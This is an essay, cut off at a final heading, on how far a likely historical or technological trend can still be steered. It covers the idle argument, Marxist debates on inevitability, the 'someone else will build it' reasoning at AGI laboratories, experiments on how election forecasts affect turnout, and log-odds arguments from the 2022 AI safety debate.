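# How far a likely historical trend can still be steered

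## What does it mean for an outcome to be likely and still open to influence?

Some historical changes, especially technological ones, look probable whatever any one person, company or government does. Historians argue about such trends in hindsight, and forecasters estimate the probability of those still to come. How probable an outcome is differs from how much it depends on what people choose to do. A high probability therefore doesn't by itself show that nobody can do much about the outcome, though people can easily read it that way and go on to argue that acting is pointless.

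Suppose informed people give some technology a 90% chance of existing by 2060. Real forecasts take this form. For example, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median expert surveyed gave a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as people) by 2075.

### What the 90% measures

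Philosophers disagree about what a probability is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* surveys the main answers. A physical chance is a feature of the world. For example, a radium atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year and, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, no further knowledge would allow a better prediction. A degree of belief is how confident a person is, given what they know. If a tossed coin has landed under a cup, the result is already settled, but someone who has not looked should be 50% confident of heads.

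The probabilities in forecasts of history are degrees of belief. The years to 2060 will happen only once, so nobody can rerun them and count how often the technology appears. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims they give a 90% probability will come true.

Two forecasters can both give a technology a 90% chance of being built but have different doubts. One is sure that engineers will build it if it is physically possible, and leaves a 10% chance that it is not. The other is sure that it is possible, and leaves a 10% chance of a worldwide ban. In the first case no choice can change the outcome, while in the second the outcome depends entirely on whether people choose to impose a ban. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that a decision-maker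 can learn little from a 20% forecast alone about whether a particular course of action would change that figure. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline changes under different investment or diplomacy.

Most forecasters will hold some mixture of the two doubts. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 90% chance that the major states leave the technology alone, in which case it has a 95% chance of existing by 2060. That leaves a 10% chance that the states restrict it together, which would cut its chance to 45%. The headline figure is the average, weighted by how likely each course is:

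0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90

The 90% therefore already includes a guess about what states will do, which has to be separated out to see what they can change. The *baseline probability* of an outcome, relative to some actor, is its chance if that actor does not change course while everyone else behaves as expected. For the major states acting together, the baseline is 95%. Their *marginal influence* is the difference their choice makes to the chance, date or form of the outcome. Counting only the chance, it is 50 percentage points. A small laboratory with no say over the restriction has a baseline of about 90% and perhaps an influence too small to notice. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) point out in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* that we cannot attribute any part of a result to an agent's decision without comparing it with what would otherwise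 have happened.

(The 45% has to be the technology's chance if states were to restrict it. That may differ from its chance in the futures where they actually do. States may find limits easier to agree on when the technology is going badly anyway, and then the restriction would get the credit for a failure that was coming regardless.)

Forecasters vary in how many of their assumptions they state. Climate scientists use a separate word, "projection", for a conditional statement about the future. *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, the glossary to the sixth assessment by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, distinguishes a projection from a prediction because it is conditional on assumptions about, for example, social, economic and technological developments that may or may not come about. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when machines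 would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told the researchers to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The answers therefore leave out the possibility of a war that stops research. The wording doesn't make clear whether they also leave out a worldwide ban, and they don't cover whether anyone would use the machines.

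Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict, because people read them and act on them. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a schedule that the whole semiconductor industry tried to keep. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecaster could reasonably have given the next doubling a high probability, partly because thousands of engineers had decided to make it happen.

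### Very probable is not the same as inevitable

An outcome is *inevitable*, for a given set of actors, if it happens under every course of action open to them. Probability is a level. Inevitability concerns what becomes of that level when people act differently. One can even be 90% confident that something is inevitable, which is the position of the forecaster whose only doubt is about physics. Crossing likelihood with sensitivity to choice gives four combinations:

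| | Choices make almost no difference | Choices make a large difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Likely** | The total solar eclipse due on 2 August 2027 takes place | A well-vaccinated country keeps measles from taking hold next year |
| **Unlikely** | A supervolcano erupts next year | A contented homeowner burns the house down tonight |

Measles elimination in the United States was a likely outcome that, unlike an eclipse, depended on constant work, and it was eventually lost. Stopping the virus takes two vaccine doses in at least 95% of the population, in every community, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025). The United States reached elimination in 2000, meaning that no strain kept circulating there for 12 months or more. For most of the next quarter-century, another year of elimination was highly probable because parents, doctors and health departments kept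 vaccinating children. Then coverage among kindergarten pupils fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026), and on 17 November 2026 PAHO withdrew the country's elimination status, with 5,412 confirmed cases so far that year. Although national coverage fell by less than three points, coverage in some communities can be far lower than the average. CNA's *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* reported that the overwhelming majority of cases were among unvaccinated people.

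Inevitability in this sense is also different from determinism, the doctrine that any state of the world allows only one later state. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, pictures possible histories as lines that start close together and then either converge or spread apart. Even fully determined lines can spread apart, since a slight difference at the start may produce a large one at the end. Historians also never know the start in full. An attempt to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, for example, is compatible with both his death and his survival. So a strict determinist can consistently hold that he might have lived and that the First World War might then not have happened. Another determinist, who thinks the lines converge, can hold that the war was inevitable because it also breaks out in the nearby histories where the archduke lives. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical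 contingency*, similarly ties contingency to sensitivity to initial conditions, which keeps the idea that human action makes a difference and sets aside the problem of free will.

### Contingency, and how finely one describes the outcome

An outcome is *contingent* when it depends on earlier events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. Both halves of the definition do work. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in a passage that *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) quotes, wrote that if any earlier stage of a history had gone differently, its end would be missing or substantially altered. The philosopher John Beatty objected that Gould had described only dependence. The 2027 eclipse depends on where the Moon was last year, but the Moon was never going to be anywhere else. What Beatty missed in Gould's account was the turning point that might have gone the other way. (Social scientists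 also use "contingent" for plain chance, for unpredictability and for free agency, as the quotations in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* show, so two people who agree that an event was contingent may not agree on much.)

Contingency comes in degrees and can fall over time. In Bouterse's example, someone who thinks the history of science is highly contingent should think that the science of 2065 was far more fixed in 2015 than in 1915, because many of the paths open in 1915 had closed by 2015.

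How contingent an outcome looks depends heavily on how specifically it is described. "Some electric lighting by 1900" is so coarse a description that many different versions of the nineteenth century would have satisfied it. A delayed shipment or a different filament would have been enough to falsify a finer description, such as "this bulb, from Edison's workshop, in 1879." Bouterse notes that much of the disagreement between people who call history contingent and people who call it inevitable depends on what each side counts as a "significantly different" result. They can agree on every fact about the light bulb and still disagree about whether it was inevitable.

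A detailed description of an outcome can never be more probable than a more general one that it implies. If a technology has a 90% chance of existing by 2060, then "it exists by 2060 and a public body controls it" has at most a 90% chance, and perhaps only 30%. The 90% covers many possible futures that may have little in common apart from the technology. Someone who can't change that total may still be able to make some of those futures more likely and others less likely.

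An event can be described so finely that everything before it made a difference. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), David Lewis gives the example of a poison that acts more slowly on a full stomach, so that the exact manner of the victim's death depends on dinner as well as on the poison. He also notes that a distant planet's gravity has a minute effect on the path of a thrown stone. Lewis answers that we may neglect negligible differences. A historical trend should therefore be described coarsely enough to leave out trivia but finely enough to keep whatever people have reason to care about. The right level of detail depends partly on a value judgement that no forecast can supply.

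Lewis was asking a different question, about what it takes for one event to cause another when a backup would have produced the same effect, but the answer is useful here. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if he had not been hanged, yet nobody denies that the hanging caused his death. Without it, he would have died at another time and in another way. Lewis therefore counts a difference in whether, when or how an effect occurs as influence.

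An actor might change *whether* the technology forecast to exist by 2060 is ever built, *when* it arrives, or what *form* it takes. Changing when it arrives can also change the order in which it and other inventions appear. Form covers who owns it, what safeguards come with it, and what it can and cannot do. A forecast with a deadline blurs the difference between whether and when. Delaying the technology from 2058 to 2062 would change the forecast's answer from yes to no but gain the world only four years, while delaying it from 2035 to 2055 would gain twenty years without changing the answer. The 90% probability does not reflect changes in form.

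### Whose influence?

Whether an outcome is open to influence depends on who is trying to influence it, and the answer for one person can be very different from the answer for a firm, a state or everyone together. Lewis describes cases in which two causes are both present and either would have been enough, so the effect depends on neither. When the two are on a par, it may be unclear whether to call each of them a cause, but the combination can still be called one.

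Suppose ten laboratories pursue the technology independently, each with a 20.6% chance of succeeding by 2060. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.794¹⁰, or about 90%. If one laboratory gives up, the chance falls to 1 − 0.794⁹, or about 87%, and it falls less if the other nine hire that laboratory's staff. Each director can therefore truthfully say that the technology is likely with or without their laboratory. Yet if all ten stopped and nobody took their place, the chance would be zero. This is consistent with what the directors say, because each is considering only what happens if one laboratory stops and the other nine continue.

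Measles in the United States followed the same pattern. A single family's decision to skip the vaccine rarely changed the odds for the country much, but the same decision by a few per cent of families, clustered in the same places, could change them a great deal.

However, a group of ten laboratories or two hundred governments does not have a single will. It has influence in practice only so far as its members can find out what the others are doing and have some reason to go along, which varies from case to case. So nobody can assess a claim that some technology is inevitable without knowing who is supposed to be unable to prevent it. The head of a company may be right that the company cannot prevent it, but wrong that a group of states could not.

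## If something will probably happen anyway, is there any reason to act?

A laboratory director who thinks a technology is coming with or without the laboratory may conclude that there is no point in helping it along or in resisting it. People have argued this way for more than two thousand years. Ancient philosophers called one version the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a work on fate from 44 BC, gives the example of a sick person deciding whether to call a doctor. Set out in full, it runs:

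1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works without the word "fate". It can start from the claim that it has always been true that you will recover. A modern version could start from the claim that a technology either will or will not exist by 2060.

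The mistake is in the words "whether or not". Even if you will recover, it doesn't follow that you would recover whatever you did, since you may be going to recover because you will call a doctor. The argument is that you will either recover or not, and the doctor's fee is wasted in both cases. This kind of reasoning works only when your choice has no effect on which case comes about, as with a bet on a coin that has already landed. A driver who reasoned this way would never wear a seat belt, because the driver will either die on the road or not, and the belt is uncomfortable in both cases.

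The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, so he had to explain why anyone should still act. Cicero reports that he distinguished simple predictions from compound ones. "Socrates will die on that day" is simple, because the day is fixed whatever Socrates does. "Laius will have a son, Oedipus" is compound, because it can't come true unless Laius sleeps with a woman. Similarly, Milo can't compete at the Olympic games without an opponent. In such cases the act and the outcome are fated together, which Chrysippus called being *co-fated*. A patient may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover as a result.

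Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, objected that if earlier causes fix everything, they also fix the call to the doctor, and then nothing is in our power. Since some things plainly are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Another worry, separate from free will, is that Chrysippus explains how calling a doctor could help but gives the patient no motive to do it, since the patient could lie in bed waiting to find out whether the call was fated too. Scholars still debate the idle argument. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a version by Alexander, an ancient critic of the Stoics, as a real problem for them, but concedes that many of his other attacks fail.

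The patient doesn't have to settle any of this, because they don't know what is fated. They can find out how often people with the disease recover with and without treatment. If the recovery rate is much higher with treatment, there is good reason to call a doctor, even if most patients recover.

### A revolution that needs revolutionaries

Marxists met the same problem in politics. *The Communist Manifesto* calls the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable" (quoted in Socialist Studies' *Historical Inevitability*, 2024), yet Marx and Engels spent much of their lives trying to bring that victory about. Critics asked why they bothered, and one of them, Rudolf Stammler, argued that nobody forms a party to assist an eclipse of the moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov, in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), called the comparison absurd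 because human action is among the conditions of a revolution but not of an eclipse.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the most compact version of this reply. In a footnote that Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* quotes, he wrote that insofar as the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is inevitable "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do", not in spite of what they may do. This is Chrysippus's answer with rationality in place of fate. Strictly speaking, though, the working class as a whole could stay at home, so the revolution is not inevitable for it, only certain or very probable given what Cohen expects workers to choose.

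For a single worker, the revolution may be inevitable even in the strict sense. If a million others are going to march, it will succeed whether or not this worker joins them. The worker will enjoy its benefits either way, but could get shot while marching. A rational, self-interested worker therefore has a good reason to stay at home, and so does each of the others. Economists call this the free-rider problem. It threatens Cohen's premise as well as his conclusion, because individually rational people may not be bound to do what would be best for all of them together.

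Jacobin's reviewer concedes that some people are more rational than others, but says this is no more a problem for Marx than for the supply and demand curves in an economics textbook. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a shopper who finds a lower price keeps the saving, while a worker who helps to win a revolution shares the gain with everyone who stayed at home. In *Rationality and Class Struggle*, Levine and Wright (1980) argue that Cohen's account leaves out "class capacities", the organised ability of a class to pursue its interests successfully. They think these capacities depend much more on a society's relations of production (roughly, who owns and controls what) than on its level of technology, so workers' interest in revolution can keep growing without their becoming any more able to carry one out.

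Plekhanov imagined a supporter who hears that the revolution is certain, says "Good!" and goes to sleep until it arrives. If S is the sum of circumstances needed for the event, and the forecaster was counting on the sleeper's contribution, *a*, then only S − *a* remains. If somebody equally capable takes the sleeper's place, the sum returns to S. If nobody does, the event may come later, less fully, or not at all.

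The sum is correct, but it doesn't determine how big *a* is. It might be considerable for a gifted organiser in a small party, but it is close to zero for one marcher in a million. The marcher may still have a different kind of reason to go, for instance that it is unfair to let others take all the risk. That reason would hold even if marching made no difference to the result.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

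If an equal takes over from Plekhanov's sleeper, the cause loses nothing. People who are uneasy about their work often reason the same way. In a 2025 Guardian essay, excerpted in his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes this reasoning at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. The heads of the leading companies believe that such a system could cause human extinction. When asked why anyone should build it, people in the field most often reply that AGI is too useful not to be built, and that if their laboratory doesn't build it, another will, "less responsibly, of course". Lovely answers that technology is the product of deliberate human choices. That is true of humanity as a whole, but the people running a single laboratory could accept it and still say that their own choice changes nothing.

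Abstaining from a project makes no difference only if someone else would do the same thing just as soon. Suppose a company is deciding whether to start a project. If it abstains, there is a 0.8 probability that a rival takes the project on and finishes a year later than the company would have. Abstaining therefore gives a 0.2 chance that the project never happens and a 0.8 chance that it happens a year later. A director who sees no reason to abstain because "someone else will do it" is ignoring both the chance of preventing the project and the delay.

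More rivals make the rounding less of an error. With two of them, each 80% likely to step in independently of the other, the chance that neither does is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The 0.8 may also depend on what the company does. If it shuts the project down, its engineers and investors may move to the rival and make replacement more likely. But if the rival was only in the field to keep up with the company, it may lose interest. (Plekhanov's sleeper has a replacement who was about to give up too, and who went back to work out of disgust at the sleeper's apathy.)

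How quickly a replacement can start depends on how scarce the necessary people are. In *Technocalvinism*, an essay against the idea that AI's path is already fixed, Luke Drago argues that few people can advance the frontier of AI. He cites a billion-dollar offer Meta made to one researcher, who turned it down. If specialists are that scarce, replacing one is neither certain nor immediate, although the size of the offer also suggests how hard companies will try.

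The remaining assumption, that the replacement would do the same thing, can fail in either direction. Suppose the company would build the project with good safeguards 70% of the time and the rival only 40% of the time:

| | No project | Project with good safeguards | Project with poor safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company goes ahead | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Company abstains | 20% | 32% | 48% |

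Abstaining makes the project less likely but a badly protected project more likely. With these numbers, a director who cares mainly about safeguards has a reason to go ahead, unless the extra year would be enough to improve the rival's safeguards. If the chance that the rival would skimp on safeguards were below 37.5%, abstaining would also make a badly protected project less likely.

"Someone worse will" is therefore a much better argument than "someone else will", but it is also easier to abuse. If two companies would each replace the other, both can believe they are the more careful one and go ahead for the sake of safety, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

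The same calculation applies to good deeds. If a chemist finds a vaccine, there may be a 0.8 probability that a colleague would otherwise have found it a year later, and a 0.2 probability that nobody ever would have. The chemist's work therefore had a 0.8 chance of making the vaccine available a year early and a 0.2 chance of producing one that would otherwise never have existed. Hardly anyone would say the chemist had achieved nothing.

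### Does replacement remove responsibility?

People are ordinarily responsible for what they do, even when someone else would have done it in their place. The man who hanged Ned Kelly killed him, although the prison would no doubt have found another hangman. A court will convict a getaway driver even if the gang had a second driver waiting.

Philosophers disagree about how much it should matter that something will probably happen anyway. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who objects to chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work more zealously. Anyone who judges actions only by their results should probably tell him to accept. Williams thought this view neglects the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do. A defender of the view can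 answer that George would be putting his own innocence ahead of the lives of the people the more zealous chemist's weapons would kill.

Being replaceable seems relevant to how much a person should give up in order to abstain. If an identical substitute would start the next morning, an engineer who quits gives up a career for almost no change in the outcome, and would need some other reason to do it. But being replaceable can't be a complete excuse. If it were, ten laboratories that built something harmful could each point to the other nine, and nobody would be responsible for something that ten groups of people did on purpose. Drago criticizes what he calls technocalvinism for using inevitability in this way, to clear people of blame for speeding up technologies that they expect to do harm.

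### Forecasts that bring about or prevent what they predict

The probability of replacement depends partly on what other people believe about it, so the director cannot treat it as a fixed fact to look up. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail causes depositors to rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, investors who expect a technology to arrive regardless can make its arrival more likely by funding it so as not to be left behind.

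Making a prediction can also help stop it from coming true. Merton had earlier given the example of Marx's prediction that wealth would become ever more concentrated and the masses ever poorer. Socialists who preached this helped workers to organise, and organised workers slowed the trend.

A forecaster can allow for such reactions. Imagine a candidate who would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. Her supporters become complacent, so her chance falls by 2 points for every 10 points by which the published figure exceeds 50%. Publishing 90% would reduce her chance to 82% and make the forecast wrong, but if the forecaster publishes 83%, her chance falls to about that figure. The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that an accurate figure always exists, provided that the public's reaction changes smoothly with the number published. Plekhanov had the same idea, writing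 that a forecaster who had "made allowance for everything" would have counted both the supporters who fall asleep on hearing the prediction and those whom it spurs on.

He expected the second group to be larger. He cited the English Puritans and the early followers of Mohammed, who combined a belief in destiny with enormous energy. He thought the effect of such a belief depends entirely on whether people see their own actions as a necessary part of the inevitable series of events. He thought most opponents of the outcome would lose heart, though some would fight harder out of despair.

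Later Marxists were less sure that supporters would keep working for a cause they expected to win. Molyneux (1995), in *Is Marxism deterministic?*, describes how Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German Social Democracy before the First World War, expected economic development to bring the working class to power more or less automatically. Kautsky thought the party's task was to build its organisation, win votes and wait. The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci thought such fatalism could be valuable after a defeat, because it let people believe that history was still on their side, but dangerous once they had a real chance of power. He had watched the Italian Socialist Party stay passive through the upheavals of 1919 and 1920.

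Cohen also saw that people who expect an outcome may give too little thought to the form it takes. Marx and Engels pictured a single new society growing in the womb of the old one. As Jacobin summarises Cohen's criticism, this led many Marxists to neglect the question of what a socialist society should look like, arguably with terrible consequences in the twentieth century.

Committed people picked these examples during political arguments. The examples suggest that belief in inevitability can make people either more or less active, but they can't show which effect is more common or how large either is.

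### Experiments on forecasts and willingness to act

Experiments on elections offer better evidence. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) studied what happens when forecasters publish a candidate's chance of winning instead of an expected share of the vote. The same polls can produce very different-looking numbers. In the invented race used in the first experiment, an expected 55% of the vote was equivalent to an 87% chance of winning.

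Researchers showed an imaginary Senate race to 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Each person saw, at random, the expected vote share of a candidate who shared their views, that candidate's chance of winning, or both. People who saw only the chance of winning were about 7% more certain of who would win than people who saw only the vote share. They also expected a bigger victory. Those who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote predicted 56.5% on average, while those who read the equivalent 87% chance predicted 64.6%. Some had confused the two numbers. Around 93% said that they would vote, whichever figures they had seen, but saying so in a survey takes no effort.

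The second experiment therefore had 1,171 people play five rounds of an election game for money, each starting with $15. In every round they belonged to one of two teams, gaining $2 if their team won and losing $2 if it lost. They could pay $1 to vote, which raised their team's chances. Before deciding, they saw their team's expected vote share and its probability of winning, both of which the researchers had in fact drawn at random.

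Players voted less as the probability of winning moved away from 50%. Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower when the probability was 20 points from even, such as 70%, and 6.9 points lower when it was 40 points from even. The 95% confidence interval for the larger effect ran from 3.6 to 10.2 points. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect on turnout.

A player who cared only about money would have voted only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result, because voting cost $1 and winning instead of losing was worth $4. That chance depends heavily on how many others are playing. But when Westwood and colleagues told players in a follow-up that their group had about 32 members, about 512, or something in between, the forecasts affected them the same way regardless. The players seem to have roughly judged whether their vote could matter and taken a lopsided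 forecast as a sign that it couldn't. This is close to the idle argument, although a 90% forecast kept only about seven players in a hundred from voting.

A game with a $1 stake leaves out party loyalty and any sense of duty, and both might make real voters harder to discourage. But Westwood and colleagues cite a study of real elections in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. They also give an example of how a forecast can affect someone with much more influence than a voter. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, the FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that he was reopening the investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later said he had felt it his duty because he was certain she would win. She lost Michigan by 0.2% and Pennsylvania by 0.7%. This experiment can't show whether overconfident forecasts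 cost her the election, but with margins that small, a change of a few points in one side's turnout would have been enough.

It is harder to say how far this applies to technology. Elections have a set date and voters soon learn who won, but an engineer or official deciding whether to resist a trend may wait decades for the result, with nothing like a vote count to measure their contribution.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025), by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares manifesto-like texts from three camps in the AI debate: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate AI development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the technology's path as predetermined, and that this narrows the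 range of policies people consider. Their own readings only partly support this conclusion, because MIRI calls for an international "off switch" and DAIR, as they describe it, thinks communities can reshape or reject AI. Since they studied only the texts, they also can't show what readers did after reading them.

Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable while those governments were also funding it. They argue that the process reinforces itself, because governments have to show a return on the money they have already spent and keep the promises they have already made.

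### Recruiting for the inevitable

Drago points out that people who call something inevitable often work hard to recruit for it. Calvin taught that God had already decided who would be saved, yet he preached incessantly. Marx regarded the revolution as a law of history and wrote a pamphlet to help start it. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published an essay arguing that this future is already determined, and it is also recruiting. Drago thinks this conduct shows that they don't truly believe the outcome is inevitable, because if they did, they wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about.

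But that is the idle argument again, and Chrysippus's answer still works. Calvin could say that God had ordained the preaching along with the conversions. Marx thought that a society could not skip stages of its development but could make the passage between them shorter and less painful. Mechanize's essay likewise leaves open the choice of whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it. It is consistent to recruit people for an inevitable outcome if they change when it happens.

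The recruiters may also be making the outcome more likely. An engineer who believes that somebody will do the work anyway is more willing to do it, so each successful recruitment makes the next replacement easier to find. In the example of the company and its rival, the probability of 0.8 would rise.

Recruiters who use this defence give up the excuse that automation would happen anyway. If new staff bring full automation forward by a year, they and the people who hired them are responsible both for the goods that people enjoy a year sooner and for the jobs that disappear before anyone has prepared. A company can't honestly tell recruits that their work will make a difference while telling critics that it makes none.

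## How much can an actor shift an outcome that is already likely?

Suppose a government or a campaign group has some influence over a technology that has a 90% chance of existing by 2060. How far it can move that probability depends on how hard it pushes and on how close the probability already is to 100%. This is easier to see in odds than in percentages.

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If an actor can halve the odds, the effect on the probability is:

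| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 49.5 to 1 | 98% | 1.0 |

Opponents of a likely outcome can move its probability further than equally effective supporters can. Doubling the odds of a 90% outcome raises its probability to only 94.7%, while halving the odds lowers it to 81.8%.

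The logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, turns these multiplications into additions. In natural logarithms, an even chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance has 2.2 and a 99% chance has 4.6. Halving the odds subtracts 0.69, whatever the starting probability. As the statistician Adam Howes explains in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020), the scale stretches probabilities near zero and one. Probabilities between 0.7% and 99.3% fit between −5 and 5, while certainty has infinite log-odds.

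### Why equal effort might mean equal steps in log-odds

Nothing so far shows that an actor who can halve the odds of one outcome could halve the odds of another with the same effort. A threshold model gives a reason to expect it. Call the strength of everything pushing for the technology, minus the strength of everything in its way, the margin. The technology arrives if the margin is above zero. Nobody knows the margin exactly, so the actor has a best guess, *m*, with some uncertainty around it. If that uncertainty follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal one) of width *s*, the probability that the technology arrives is

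p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/s))

which rearranges to

log-odds of p = m/s

If each unit of opposing effort lowers the margin by *k*, it lowers the log-odds by *k/s*, whatever the starting probability *p*. A small effort lowers the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*)*k/s* per unit. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%, the same small effort lowers a 50% probability by nearly three times as many percentage points as a 90% probability, and about 25 times as many as a 99% probability.

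Effort changes an outcome only if the margin is small without it. Someone who gives a technology a 99% chance of success thinks the margin is probably much too large for one more unit of opposition to remove. *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty* (2025) uses a similar model for people of high and low ability working on easy and difficult tasks. Extra effort helps most when a person is closest to the threshold for success, so an able person can be more likely than a less able one to succeed at an easy task but gain less from trying harder. This holds for any symmetrical distribution with a single peak.

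The exact rate at which influence shrinks does depend on the logistic shape, and Howes notes that statisticians use it largely because it is mathematically convenient, which is no evidence that it is realistic. Suppose an effort is just big enough to bring an even chance down to 33%. Its effect on likelier outcomes varies with the shape of the uncertainty:

| Shape of the uncertainty | 90% becomes | 99% becomes |
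| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal (thin tails) | 80.3% | 97.1% |
| Logistic | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| Cauchy (very fat tails) | 87.9% | 98.98% |

When an outcome is already 90% likely, the normal and logistic curves give nearly the same result. At 99%, the effort achieves nearly twice as much under the normal curve as under the logistic, and almost nothing under the Cauchy curve. The model is therefore a reasonable guide for outcomes that are likely but not close to certain, but a poor one for precise calculations at extreme probabilities.

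Each unit of effort also probably doesn't lower the margin by the same amount. The first lawyer to work on a treaty will probably achieve more than the thousandth. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many disparate problems, such as a branch of research or lobbying for a range of related policies. Under this law, each doubling of resources produces the same gain.

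An earlier piece for the Global Priorities Project argues for roughly the same pattern when there is a single problem and nobody knows how hard it is. The pattern does not hold when people know something about the difficulty. If a slow, repetitive method would certainly work with 100,000 units of resources, returns behave quite differently near that figure. Similarly, if a treaty takes effect once 30 states ratify it, the thirtieth ratification has a much larger direct effect than the twelfth, although the twelfth may still make the thirtieth more likely.

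Actors also rarely know *k*, the effect of a unit of their own effort. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on working towards distant goals, describes the analysts who helped manage the American war in Vietnam. They tracked what they could count, such as sorties and kill ratios, and those numbers improved while the United States lost the war. A group that opposes a technology could likewise count its signatures and meetings without knowing whether it had changed the odds.

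### Agreeing on progress while disagreeing about the odds

AI safety researchers argued about this scale in April 2022, after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. He suggested that people should aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and he measured dignity in log-odds of survival, so doubling a one-in-a-million chance is worth as much as raising the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* granted for the sake of argument that people should maximise these log-odds, but objected that the slogan was too depressing to help them do so.

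Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, rejected most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the unit. He asked readers to suppose that he put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Yudkowsky put it at 99%, and that a major research advance then cut their estimates to 10% and 98%. In percentages, they seem to disagree about the advance's importance, since Christiano's estimate has halved and Yudkowsky's has fallen by about a hundredth. But Christiano's odds of catastrophe have fallen from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 2.25, and Yudkowsky's from 99:1 to 49:1, a factor of about 2. They nearly agree about how much the advance helped, but disagree about how bad the situation was beforehand.

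Others in the discussion compared the problem to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 makes a random guess ten times as likely to succeed, whether the lock has three dials or ten. Another comparison was to plane crash survivors who know that the shore is to the west but not how far away it is. The optimist thinks it is just over the horizon and the pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles off, but they can agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west.

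Most people could work on another problem instead, so it matters a great deal whether they have a realistic chance of changing the outcome. Halving the odds of a disaster that is 50% likely lowers its probability by about 17 percentage points. Halving the odds of an equally bad disaster that is 99% likely lowers its probability by only about 1 point, though the change in log-odds is the same.

Another participant showed that maximising average log-odds can lead to bad choices. Suppose one plan is equally likely to give humanity a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, while another gives it a certain 0.5% chance. The first plan gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose it. But its average log-odds correspond to a 0.32% chance, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the second. The same rule could make people avoid learning how bad their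 situation is, because their possible new estimates would have lower average log-odds than their current one.

Yudkowsky replied that probability is what matters in the long run, and that log-odds are a guide for the short run, when the chances are low and there should be many more opportunities to improve them. A gambler who plans to keep betting similarly stakes only part of the bankroll each time. Later in 2022, Christiano made a related argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, saying that if things look doomed, trying to raise the log-odds is a robust way to prepare for lucky breaks that nobody can predict. Both arguments concern the value of partial progress that later events might complete. Neither is a reason to count a one-point fall as worth more than one point when choosing between two finished projects.

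### Forecasts of 90% that leave different amounts of room

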